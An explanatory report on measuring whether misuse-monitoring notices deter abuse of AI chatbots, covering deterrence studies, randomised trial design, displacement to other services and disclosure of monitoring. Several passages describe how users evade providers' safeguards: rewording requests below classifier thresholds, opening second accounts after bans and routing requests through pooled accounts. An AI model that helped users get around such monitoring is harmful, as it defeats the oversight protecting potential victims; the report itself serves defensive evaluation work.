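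CrimeSolutions rates these banners "Ineffective" and the decoy-site warnings "Effective". One likely reason is that the men on the fitness website saw the warning before they had done anything, while the hackers saw it after breaking in. Some intruders may also have been automated programs, which a warning doesn't deter. If so, a notice on a chatbot's website would do little to reduce misuse through software that sends requests automatically.

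### Police advertisements and cyberattacks

Anyone can pay a "booter" service ten or twenty dollars a month to flood a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling young people who searched for these services that such attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks on targets in the United Kingdom and the United States.

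Attacks grew in both countries during 2017. On an index set at 100 in June 2016, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed flat until August, about two months after the campaign ended, then jumped and began growing again. The advertisements therefore seem to have stopped British growth for about eight months without reducing the existing level much. That makes sense if they deterred new customers and had less effect on people who already had a booter account.

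The comparison isn't randomised, and other things happened at the same time. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS on 19 December 2017, just before the advertisements began, and attacks on British targets were about 20 per cent lower for the next three weeks. The sentencing could explain the start of the flat period but probably not the rest of it.

This study measured outcomes much better than the Pornhub evaluation did. Researchers ran decoy servers that attackers unknowingly used to direct traffic at their victims, and the servers recorded who was under attack. People who bought attacks couldn't hide them by describing them differently, but they could switch to a kind of attack the servers didn't record. Collier and colleagues believe some did after an American police operation in December 2018.

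The same data offer a little evidence on whether the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and the vDOS sentence preceded a worldwide drop in attacks of 24 per cent that lasted three weeks. The December 2018 operation, in which the FBI arrested operators and seized 15 website addresses, preceded a drop of about a third that lasted ten weeks. This fits the idea that certainty matters more, but the operation also made attacks harder to buy.

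Repeated operations also don't reliably have the same effect. *Taking Down Booters*, on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a wave of takedowns in December 2022 cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks, but another in May 2023 had almost no effect.

### Experiments with AI chatbots

Two experiments from 2026 are more relevant to AI misuse, but neither tested a notice about monitoring for misuse. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces about remote work with help from a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine didn't. Tabach assigned people to the two groups alternately, in order of arrival, instead of at random.

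Warned and unwarned writers produced similar texts. The median score for how much of a text matched the chatbot's replies, where 1 means a straight copy, was 0.953 in the warned group and 0.978 in the unwarned group. Sentence length, vocabulary and use of "I" also overlapped heavily. But the experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect. With nine people in one group and twelve in the other, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference exceeded 1.2 standard deviations, enough to put nearly nine in ten warned writers above the unwarned average.

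The warning may have changed how people worked. Warned writers took 693 seconds per task on average, compared with 571 for unwarned writers, and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. Some avoided the chatbot altogether, which no unwarned writer did. If misusers reacted the same way, some would leave longer conversations in the logs and others would leave none.

Tabach then asked 251 judges which text in each pair a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54 per cent of 1,999 comparisons. The reported p-value of 0.0002 assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all use the same 41 texts, so the evidence is much weaker than that value implies. Without one warned writer, who never used the chatbot, the share falls to 52 per cent.

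The warning also threatened no penalty. Tabach cites two studies of plagiarism, where students had more to lose. At one medical school, the plagiarism rate fell from 21 to 2 per cent across successive classes after staff introduced detection software together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, the rate fell less, from 20.5 to 16.2 per cent, after a warning about the software alone. This suggests that a notice needs a believable consequence behind it, but the students and courses also differed. Some students may also have learned to paraphrase well enough to avoid detection by the software.

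In the second, much larger experiment, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot after moderators or automatic filters had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated it toxic. Of the 893 people who agreed, some were in a control group that had no contact with the chatbot. The others got one of five versions, which used approaches such as telling stories, explaining the community's rules or asking about behaviour they weren't proud of.

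Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. None of the versions, individually or combined, significantly changed toxicity, further removals, account suspensions or activity. Yet 34 per cent of conversations in the second wave contained some self-reflection, and a few people promised to do better. People who had reflective conversations didn't improve more than the others, so a provider shouldn't judge whether a notice works by how sorry users sound.

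This experiment tested persuasion and can't show what a warning does. Everyone in it, including the control group, had just had a comment removed and received a message through the moderators' channel, so they all had reason to believe that someone was watching. Any effect of that belief would cancel out when the groups are compared.

### Setting up a trial of a monitoring notice

A provider can test a notice on its own users without changing the monitoring. It should assign whole accounts at random, because a person who has seen the notice in one conversation will remember it in the next. Accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device should go into the same group. Otherwise, someone who sees the notice on one account could move the misuse to another that doesn't show it. Misuse would then fall in one group and rise in the other, and the notice would appear to work even though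 no misuse had stopped.

The trial needs three groups. One sees the monitoring notice, another sees a message of the same size about something neutral, such as a new feature, and the third sees nothing. Comparing the first two separates the effect of the notice's content from the effect of the interruption, which the decoy-site trials couldn't fully do. The model, the classifier and the rules for bans must be the same for all three groups.

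Before the trial starts, the provider should write down its main outcome, how long it will measure that outcome, which accounts it will exclude and which subgroups it will examine. If it tests six unrelated outcomes instead of one and the notice does nothing, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. Publishing the plan in advance stops the provider from choosing the most flattering result.

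The main outcome should be a kind of harm that users can't hide by rewording their messages.

| Measure | Why rewording doesn't help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads that match known illegal images | The file keeps the same digital fingerprint | Covers only one kind of misuse |
| Reports from victims, police or other companies, traced to an account | The evidence comes from outside the chat | Misses harm that nobody notices, and may arrive months later |
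| Review of randomly chosen accounts by people who don't know which group each is in | Reviewers see the replies and the whole history, so they can judge what the user obtained | Reviewers still miss some disguised misuse |

None of these is perfect, because a warned user might upload a different file or hide evidence better outside the chat. The provider should also use known disguised cases again to check that reviewers catch the same share of them in each group.

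The flag rate is an unreliable alternative, even though it covers every account at no extra cost. If users respond to the notice by disguising their misuse, flags can fall without any fall in misuse. This can happen even in a randomised trial, and a larger trial would only make the provider more confident in the wrong answer. Flags can also hide a real fall in misuse. For example, the notice may prompt worried users to ask whether the police will see their questions about drugs, and the classifier may flag those conversations.

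Flags are still useful as a secondary outcome. If they drop sharply while traced reports of harm stay level, the provider should check whether people are disguising misuse and whether harmless users are avoiding sensitive subjects. Counting conversations on lawful but sensitive topics would help reveal this avoidance.

#### How many accounts it takes

Misuse is rare, so the trial has to be large. If *p*1 is the share of accounts that misuse the service without the notice and *p*2 the share with it, then

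accounts per group = 7.85 × [*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2)] / (*p*1 − *p*2)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of accounts with misuse from 0.20 to 0.15 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, the trial needs about 110,000 accounts in each group. The groups would then contain about 220 and 165 accounts with misuse. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 20, so a gap of 55 would usually be distinguishable from chance.

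| Misuse with the notice, down from 0.20% | Relative fall | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 10% | 744,000 |
| 0.16% | 20% | 176,000 |
| 0.15% | 25% | 110,000 |
| 0.10% | 50% | 23,500 |

A warning may reduce misuse by less than 25 per cent. The legal warnings on the decoy sites reduced attempts to enter by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, but the changes in the Pornhub figures were between 9 and 20 per cent, and the banners barely affected what hackers did. A provider needs nearly seven times as many accounts to detect a fall of 10 per cent as to detect one of 25 per cent.

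These numbers also apply only if the provider can identify every account that misused the service. If it detects only half of them in each group, it needs about 220,000 accounts per group to detect the fall to 0.15 per cent. If it relies on outside reports that reveal one case in ten, it needs about 1.1 million. Assigning linked accounts to the same group raises the number further, because accounts run by the same person tend to behave alike.

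The trial should run for at least six months, because the effect of the Pornhub warning weakened most after three months. The provider should also plan to report each month's results separately. If a notice halved misuse in the first month and did nothing afterwards, a one-month trial would show a 50 per cent fall, but the average monthly fall over six months would be only about 8 per cent.

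## Checking whether misuse has moved elsewhere

Even a well-run trial of a warning shows only what happened on the service that displayed it. Some of the people who stopped misusing that service may be doing the same thing elsewhere, where the provider has no log. The value of a fall in misuse therefore depends on how many people moved and how much harm they can do there.

### Where misuse can go

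Criminologists classify displacement by whether the offender changes the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Barr and Pease (1990), in *Crime Placement, Displacement and Deflection*, added the case in which a new offender takes the old one's place, as when someone takes over an arrested drug dealer's customers. For AI misuse, it is more useful to classify displacement by who could still see the misuse.

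| Where the misuse goes | What the original account's log shows | Who might see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Another account on the same service | The misuse stops | The provider, if it can link the accounts |
| Another company's service | The misuse stops | The other company |
| A model on the user's own computer | The misuse stops | Nobody, until the harm reaches a victim |
| Another method, such as hiring a translator for a scam | The misuse stops | Victims, banks or the police |

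Disguise is also a change of method, but the conversation stays in the log, where better detection could still find it. A user may also wait for the monitoring to ease. If a provider announces a month of extra checks, some misuse may come back the month after, so the count needs to continue well after any such measure ends.

### When nearby places improve too

When enforcement reduces crime in one area, crime sometimes falls in nearby areas too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd, who introduced the term in 1994, gave two explanations. Offenders may overestimate how far the new enforcement reaches, or they may decide that the crime isn't worth the effort of going elsewhere. If the first explanation applies to AI misuse, someone who reads about an arrest that followed a conversation with Claude might become more careful with ChatGPT too.

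In street crime, diffusion is about as common as displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the tests for it, and signs of diffusion in 27 per cent. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime that the measure had achieved. Bowers and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 evaluations of policing focused on particular areas and also found diffusion at least as likely as displacement.

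Interviews with offenders suggest why so many give up. When Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did if something prevented a burglary, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target. After a police crackdown in a London park, sex workers told another researcher that they had stopped because the obvious alternative area was too far away.

Distance does much less to stop people from switching chatbots. They can open a competing service in another browser tab, and it works in much the same way, so displacement rates for street crime probably understate how easily people move between AI services.

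The studies in the reviews also mostly checked for the kind of displacement that is easiest to measure, a move to neighbouring streets, and found it in 23 per cent of tests. In Guerette and Bowers's review, researchers looked for a move to another time in only 5 per cent of tests, but found one in 36 per cent of those. They looked for a switch to other targets in 14 per cent of tests, and found one in 33 per cent of those. Researchers may have run these tests mainly where they already suspected a move, so the higher rates don't prove that such moves are more common.

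Changes of method are the closest parallel to disguise, but most of the evaluations could not measure them reliably. An exception is Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004), which studied gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. It found that burglary in the area fell substantially, but that burglars gradually began entering more often through the front, a change that an analyst checking in the first few weeks would have missed.

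### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised a simple measure of how large any displacement is compared with the original improvement. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula as

quotient = (*B*1/*C*1 − *B*0/*C*0) / (*A*1/*C*1 − *A*0/*C*0)

*A* is the number of crimes in the area with the new measure, *B* the number in an area to which crime might move, and *C* the number in a comparison area that the measure shouldn't affect. The 0 marks the period before the measure and the 1 the period after it. Dividing by *C* removes changes that happened everywhere.

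Suppose a watched AI service has 400 cases of misuse before a monitoring notice and 250 after it. Cases on an alternative service rise from 200 to 260, and a comparison service stays at 1,000. Then

quotient = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.25 − 0.40) = 0.06 / −0.15 = −0.4

If the notice caused both changes, 60 of the 150 cases that disappeared (40 per cent) moved to the alternative, and the two services together have 90 fewer cases.

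A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the improvement. A quotient below −1 means the alternative got worse by more than the watched service improved. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. For example, if cases on the alternative had fallen from 200 to 170, the quotient would be 0.2. These readings hold only if the watched service improved relative to the comparison, because otherwise there was no improvement for displacement to cancel.

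Whether misuse appears to have moved elsewhere depends heavily on the comparison service. In every case in the table below, the watched service falls from 400 to 250 and the alternative rises from 200 to 260.

| Comparison service, from 1,000 to | Fall on the watched service beyond the general trend | Rise on the alternative beyond the general trend | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 230 | 20 | −0.09 |
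| 1,000 | 150 | 60 | −0.40 |
| 800 | 70 | 100 | −1.43 |

If misuse was growing by a fifth everywhere, the alternative would have reached 240 cases even without the notice, so hardly any misuse moved there. If misuse was instead shrinking by a fifth, the notice increased misuse overall.

A good comparison is hard to find because misuse could also move to any other AI service. Suppose 60 cases moved to the alternative and another 60 to the comparison service, whose count rises to 1,060. Moved cases then account for 80 per cent of the fall, but the quotient is only −0.28. A safer comparison would be the same kind of misuse in a country where nobody has seen the notice, as long as news of it hasn't spread there.

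Disguise causes the opposite error. If 75 of the 150 missing cases are still on the watched service but disguised so that its classifier misses them, the real fall is only 75 and the quotient is −0.8. The formula also assumes that the alternative's classifier catches the same share of misuse as before, so both services need to retest their classifiers with disguised cases.

The share that moved is also uncertain because of chance. With counts of this size, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 8 to 92 per cent if the cases are independent. Cahill warns that the quotient is a descriptive measure, designed to reveal possible displacement or diffusion but not to measure its absolute size. She applied it to crime around five public housing sites during redevelopment. In Washington, she consistently found signs of diffusion across different areas and periods, while in Milwaukee the results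 were mixed. A provider should likewise calculate several versions of the quotient, with different destinations and periods, and publish them all.

### The second series is usually missing

A provider can count *A*, and perhaps *C*, in its own logs. But any record of *B* is in another company's logs, and that company may define misuse differently, use a weaker classifier or not want to publish a number that makes it look bad. *B* may also go unrecorded, because a model on someone's own computer sends nothing to a provider.

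Social media researchers have an easier task because many posts are public, but they still struggle to follow people from one site to another. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examines Voat, a site similar to Reddit, after Reddit acted against several communities. The study could not match individuals across the two sites, so it could not show that any particular person had moved. Voat was also only one possible destination. The study found that talk about moving to Voat did not always coincide with activity there. Forum posts that recommend an unmonitored chatbot are therefore poor evidence that many people have switched to it.

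Competing AI companies could supply some of the missing data on misuse over time without sharing conversations. Each would run the same classifier on its own logs, test it on the same disguised cases and publish a monthly count for each type of misuse. The counts would show misuse moving between participating companies, but people who switched to a company outside the scheme or ran their own model would still appear to have stopped misusing AI.

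Another approach is to count the resulting harm outside AI services. Email companies can count phishing messages and banks can count reported frauds, whichever model the offender used. These counts also include crimes committed without AI, so a change in misuse of one service may be too small to notice. They are most useful when a provider can pick out a narrow kind of harm that depends heavily on its service.

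### What happened after other bans and crackdowns

#### Reddit communities that moved

In 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a community of men who resented their lack of sexual partners, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of the pro-Trump community r/The_Donald from posting. Leaders of each community backed a new website for members to move to. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) compared activity in the 120 days before each intervention with activity on the new website in the 120 days after it. Daily posts fell by 55 per cent of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73 per cent for r/Incels.

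The remaining members posted more often on average, which could suggest that the bans had provoked them. To check, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched people who kept the same username on both sites, 8,651 in the Trump community and 286 in the other. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, but their typical number of posts fell on the new sites, by about 43 per cent in the Trump community and 31 per cent in the other. The average therefore rose because less active members dropped out.

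Among matched members of the Trump community who wrote toxic posts both before and after the move, the share of their posts that were toxic rose by about 32 per cent. The corresponding rise in the other community was 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

A smaller but more toxic community may still do less harm. In the Trump community, the toxic share of posts about its main enemies rose by 42 per cent. If posts about those enemies stayed equally common relative to other posts, the number of toxic ones would have fallen to about 0.45 × 1.42, or 64 per cent of its former level. This estimate covers only the site that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked. After the ban on r/Incels, a community called r/Braincels reportedly became popular on Reddit, so the true reduction was probably smaller.

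The people who move can also affect those already at the destination. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. Toxicity doubled in Voat's general-interest communities, although in most months fewer than 5 per cent of newcomers became central members. Loosely organised groups scattered into these communities, while groups with a strong shared ideology stayed in their own. The finding about toxicity applies poorly to private chatbots, whose users don't read each other's conversations. The finding about scattering is more relevant, since people who misuse chatbots often have no common meeting place and no leader to direct them, which makes their destinations harder to track.

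#### Sellers of cyberattacks

Police takedowns of booters, websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections, reduced attacks only briefly, as the previous section described. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines where the sellers and customers went. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

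Some sellers had prepared for this. After a similar operation in December 2018, one moved to a web address it had registered six months earlier but never used. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that the new address was among the world's million most visited websites three days after the seizure.

The booters that came back after the first wave attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by much less and soon recovered. Some of the fall in attacks may also have been an ordinary Christmas lull. Tracking only the returning booters would therefore have overstated how many customers gave up. Statistics published by the booters suggest that small new sellers accounted for the recovery. Many customers already knew of alternatives, since a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other.

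The recovery in attacks is the best argument for measuring harm where it arrives. Vu and colleagues could detect it because decoy servers and a network security company recorded attacks regardless of who had sold them. Customers can switch between booters, which sell these attacks, within minutes, as they can between chatbots. However, the police closed the sellers' sites, while a monitored chatbot stays open, so its users have less reason to leave.

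#### Tax and customs

People sometimes move an offence to another line of the same form instead of going elsewhere. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their reported revenue was lower than other parties' records implied. Firms that corrected their returns reported more revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar, so their taxable profit rose by only about 4 cents. An official who checked only the revenue line would have greatly overestimated the effect of the notices on taxable profit.

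Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, found something similar in Philippine customs. Importers had avoided duty by keeping shipments below the value at which inspection began. When the government lowered that value, importers used this method less but sent more goods through duty-exempt export zones. The goods that shifted amounted to 2.7 per cent of all imports from the affected countries, and Yang could not rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which makes sense if finding a new method takes initial effort that only large savings justify.

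The same should apply to AI misuse. Someone who casually asks for something forbidden may not bother to set up another model, while a criminal business that uses a chatbot every day can spread that effort over thousands of requests. Displacement may therefore involve a small share of the people who misuse AI but a large share of harmful requests. The tax and customs studies concern organisations with a lot of money at stake, so they are a better guide to professional misuse than to casual misuse.

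### Other accounts and other models

#### A second account

Moving to another account on the same service should be the easiest kind of displacement to detect, since the provider holds both logs. But detection can still fail. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the attacker's first ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the attacker continued talking to ChatGPT on a second one, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

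In its letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI wrote that it already had a system for spotting people who return after being banned, including for violent activity. The system missed the second account, and OpenAI promised to improve its detection.

Plaintiffs suing over the shooting claim that the attacker used the second account to keep planning scenarios of gun violence, Courthouse News reports. One suit also alleges that the ban was a one-off deactivation and that OpenAI's published guidance explained how to sign up again, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). These claims come from one side of the dispute, and OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's questions about the second account.

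A provider could estimate how often banned users return by choosing 200 banned accounts at random and having investigators look for successors through shared devices, payment details and continuing projects. If they found successors to 30 accounts, the return rate would be at least 15 per cent, provided that all the links were right. To estimate how many the investigators missed, staff could open test accounts, have them banned and sign up again while trying to hide the connection. If investigators found half of the returning staff, the estimated return rate would be 30 per cent. The real rate could be higher, since determined offenders may hide better than staff do. It could also be lower, since investigators may wrongly link people in one household who share a computer or a bank card.

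#### Pooled and resold access

Linking accounts works badly when users don't hold their accounts themselves. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing number of services that route users' requests through pools of AI accounts, sometimes from several companies, and tools that register new accounts automatically. Google observed groups linked to China using or trying to use both, and said such arrangements can hide individual patterns of use and protect an operation from bans.

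A service that pools accounts may send several people's requests through one account and spread one person's requests over many. When the provider bans an account, the service can send the next request through another, perhaps without the user noticing, so misuse can continue while the number of banned accounts rises. Google suggests that providers look for network data associated with these services, which would let them treat the whole pool as one source. People also use these services to share costs, so using one doesn't prove that someone is misusing the model.

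#### Several models at once

Some operators already use more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a wider effort that involved hundreds of staff and used locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

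In this case, OpenAI could see what happened after the refusal only because the user came back to have the paperwork edited. A more careful user would have left a single refused request in the logs, which an analyst might have counted as prevented misuse.

Using several models isn't proof of displacement, however. OpenAI notes in its summary of the report that operators may use different models at different points in their work. If an operator already did part of the job on another model, only an increase there after a ban or refusal would be displacement. The virology platform described earlier had arranged in advance to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In a case like that, the provider's log would contain no pause, no angry rewording and none of the worst requests.

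#### Models without a provider

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work. Large models need expensive hardware, which users can rent. The rental company may keep records, but it has no particular reason to search them for misuse.

The appeal of moving to an open-weight model depends partly on how good the model is. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so a user who leaves a monitored service for one gives up the latest improvements but keeps most of what the service could do earlier in the year.

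As open-weight models improve, people with something to hide have less reason to stay on monitored services. Misuse in a provider's log could then decline steadily over several years even if its monitoring and the total amount of misuse stayed the same. A provider should check whether such a decline coincides with major open-weight releases before crediting its own safeguards.

### When partial displacement still reduces harm

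If the misuse that moves does the same harm as before, any displacement below 100 per cent leaves less harm overall. In the earlier example, 150 cases left the watched service and 60 moved, so the moved cases would have to be 2.5 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. In general, total harm falls if

share that moved < harm per case on the watched service / harm per case in the new place

Misuse that moves to another service may well do more harm per case, because the watched service was blocking some of it. Suppose the watched service blocked half of attempts, and the alternative blocks none but has a weaker model that makes each attempt only 80 per cent as effective. If a successful attempt on the watched service does 1 unit of harm, the average attempt does 0.5 units there and 0.8 on the alternative. Total harm then falls only if less than 62.5 per cent of the misuse that leaves the watched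 service moves to the alternative and the rest stops.

| Of 150 cases that left | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 moved (40%) | 75 | 48 | −36% |
| 105 moved (70%) | 75 | 84 | +12% |

These numbers are invented, and a provider will rarely know the real ones precisely, but it can still work out the break-even share and judge whether displacement is likely to exceed it. If a service blocks very little misuse, the break-even share is high and monitoring that drives misuse away is probably worthwhile. Driving misuse away from a service that blocks nearly everything can easily backfire, because even a small amount succeeding elsewhere may be more than would have succeeded before.

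If someone planning an attack moves from a provider's service to a model on their home computer, the provider can no longer block their requests or warn the police. The estimated harm per case should therefore include the loss of that warning. This loss is greatest for rare, serious violence, where the harm from a few people moving could outweigh the benefit of many others giving up minor misuse.

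How much a weaker model hinders misuse also depends on the type of misuse. A scammer who needs love letters translated loses almost nothing by switching to last year's model, so monitoring helps only if the scammer stops or loses time switching. Someone searching for unknown flaws in software may need the newest model. Keeping that person off it for a few months can prevent real damage if the software's maintainers find and fix the flaws in that time.

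## Deciding how visible the monitoring should be

What a provider tells people about monitoring partly determines whether they stop misusing the service, disguise what they are doing, or leave. The provider can decide separately whether to disclose that it monitors conversations, what it looks for, and what happens after a flag. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) states that the company monitors use and enforces its rules, and that people who break them may lose access. Readers learn little from it about what triggers a flag or how likely a ban is.

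In November 2026 OpenAI became more specific about the consequences of one kind of misuse when it announced, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), people who try to find sexual images of children on ChatGPT will get a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. Anyone measuring the effect of these warnings should count requests only after the pause ends, because users can't send any during it, whether or not the warning worked.

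### Announcing where the checks fall

A provider's classifiers can screen every conversation, but its reviewers and investigators can look closely at only some. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, offers a way to decide whether to tell users which kinds of request get that attention. Suppose police can patrol only a few miles of a long road. If they keep the location secret, drivers face the same small chance of a fine on every mile. If they announce it, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. Secrecy is better if that small chance deters speeding along the whole road. If it doesn't, announcing the location at least slows drivers on the patrolled stretch.

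In the same way, suppose a provider can check 10 per cent of its traffic, and each act of misuse is worth 1 to the user. If every check on misuse catches it, deterrence theory predicts that misuse stops when

chance of a check × penalty > 1

The provider can spread its checks evenly across all categories of request, or announce that it will check 20 per cent of the traffic in half of them and none in the rest. All categories have the same amount of traffic and misuse.

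| Penalty | Checks | Chance × penalty | Misuse deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Even | 0.6 | None |
| 6 | Announced, on half the categories | 1.2 there, 0 elsewhere | Half |
| 15 | Even | 1.5 | All |
| 15 | Announced, on half the categories | 3.0 there, 0 elsewhere | Half |

With a penalty of 6, moving the checks deters misuse only if the provider announces the move. Otherwise users would still expect a 10 per cent chance everywhere and would carry on. With a penalty of 15, announcing the gaps would bring back misuse that evenly spread checks had deterred.

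The largest share of categories that the provider can protect is roughly

share of traffic it can check × penalty / gain from misuse

For a penalty of 6, this is 60 per cent, so the provider could announce checks on slightly more than half the categories. Once the penalty exceeds 10, checks spread evenly across the categories deter everyone, and the provider has no reason to announce gaps.

A provider can also change the announced categories over time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly chosen periods of especially heavy enforcement. A provider could concentrate on investment fraud one month and malware the next, although a patient offender could wait for the focus to change.

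#### What the model leaves out

Real users don't all gain the same amount from misuse. Suppose half of the misuse is worth 0.5 to the user and half is worth 1.5, so the average is still 1. With a penalty of 6, evenly spread checks now deter all the low-value misuse, which is half the total. Announced checks deter low-value misuse in only half the categories, which is a quarter of the total, and they deter none of the high-value misuse. A provider that knew only the average would choose announced checks, even though they deter half as much misuse.

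Reviewers also miss some of the misuse they check. If they recognise only half of it, a penalty of 15 has the same effect as one of 7.5, and checks spread evenly deter nobody in the original example. Disguising misuse can therefore weaken deterrence as well as make it harder to measure misuse.

Another difficulty is that users can change categories more easily than drivers can change roads. Someone who wants a phishing email can call it marketing. If everyone the announced checks would have deterred did this, the announcement would achieve nothing. The model also leaves out the harmless users whom checks put off, and it gives all misuse equal weight, whereas a provider would want to check most closely for the worst harms.

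### Pollution on unmonitored days

American air-quality rules provide a real test of predictable checks. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency allows many sites to measure fine particles on only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to see what happened at 1,193 sites on the other five days.

Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual standard, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site that monitored one day in six closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that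 had been monitored.

Local governments seem to have played a part. They were about 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They had a strong reason to care about the readings because a county that fails the standard faces stricter controls on its factories and may lose highway funding.

The announced checks reduced pollution on the days they covered, and Zou found little sign that it moved to other days. But the checks also made the readings misleading. If pollution is 1.6 per cent lower on the one monitored day in six, the six-day average falls by about 0.3 per cent, while the monitored day's reading is about 1.3 per cent below that average. If pollution is 7 per cent lower, the reading is nearly 6 per cent too low. A provider can announce some checks to deter misuse, but it should estimate prevalence from checks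 that users can't predict.

More frequent checks may solve much of the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. But Zou found a response at the subset of those sites that were far from any daily monitor, so more frequent checks don't rule out gaming.

The effect sizes don't carry over to AI, because chatbot users have no calendar of reviews and no local government coordinates them. The closest parallel would be announcing a month of extra checks or a list of priority categories. Providers also have no satellite, and the nearest substitute, reports from victims and other companies, covers much less.

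Sometimes the people under observation control the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found signs of strategic shutdowns among groups of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Business customers have a similar option if they can choose a service that stores no text. Providers should therefore publish how much of their traffic these services leave out of the logs.

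### What European law requires

In Europe, a provider can't keep the existence of monitoring secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people why they collect personal data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty applies before a company passes the data on, and Constantin explains that it applies whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The fact that OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames therefore doesn't excuse the company from telling users about them. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

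The Digital Services Act also requires services that host users' content to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including automated decisions and human review, and to give reasons when they restrict a user. These services must inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. These duties apply less clearly to private conversations with a chatbot than to public posts.

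None of this requires a provider to publish a list of trigger words or the score at which its classifier flags a conversation. The data protection rules do require a provider to explain the logic behind significant decisions made entirely by software, but it can explain the main factors without disclosing the exact formula.

A provider can also comply without informing many people, since few users read terms or help pages. Christakis recommends a clear notice in the chat window saying that people may review conversations and how long the provider keeps the reviewed ones. He also warns that if a chatbot sounds like a trusted adviser and keeps inviting disclosure, telling users not to share anything sensitive mostly shifts responsibility onto them.

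### Openness about rules, secrecy about triggers

The reasons for openness apply outside Europe too. People should be able to learn a rule before they lose an account for breaking it. Monitoring also can't deter people who don't know about it. And people who don't know what a provider does with their chats may reveal more than they would want to, as Christakis points out, or avoid useful questions for no reason.

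The main argument for secrecy is that people adapt to what they know about a classifier, for example by rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold. This is a good reason to hide the threshold but a poor reason to hide the usage rules, because telling users that they may not write malware barely helps an offender. Telling them that a certain phrase raises the score helps a lot.

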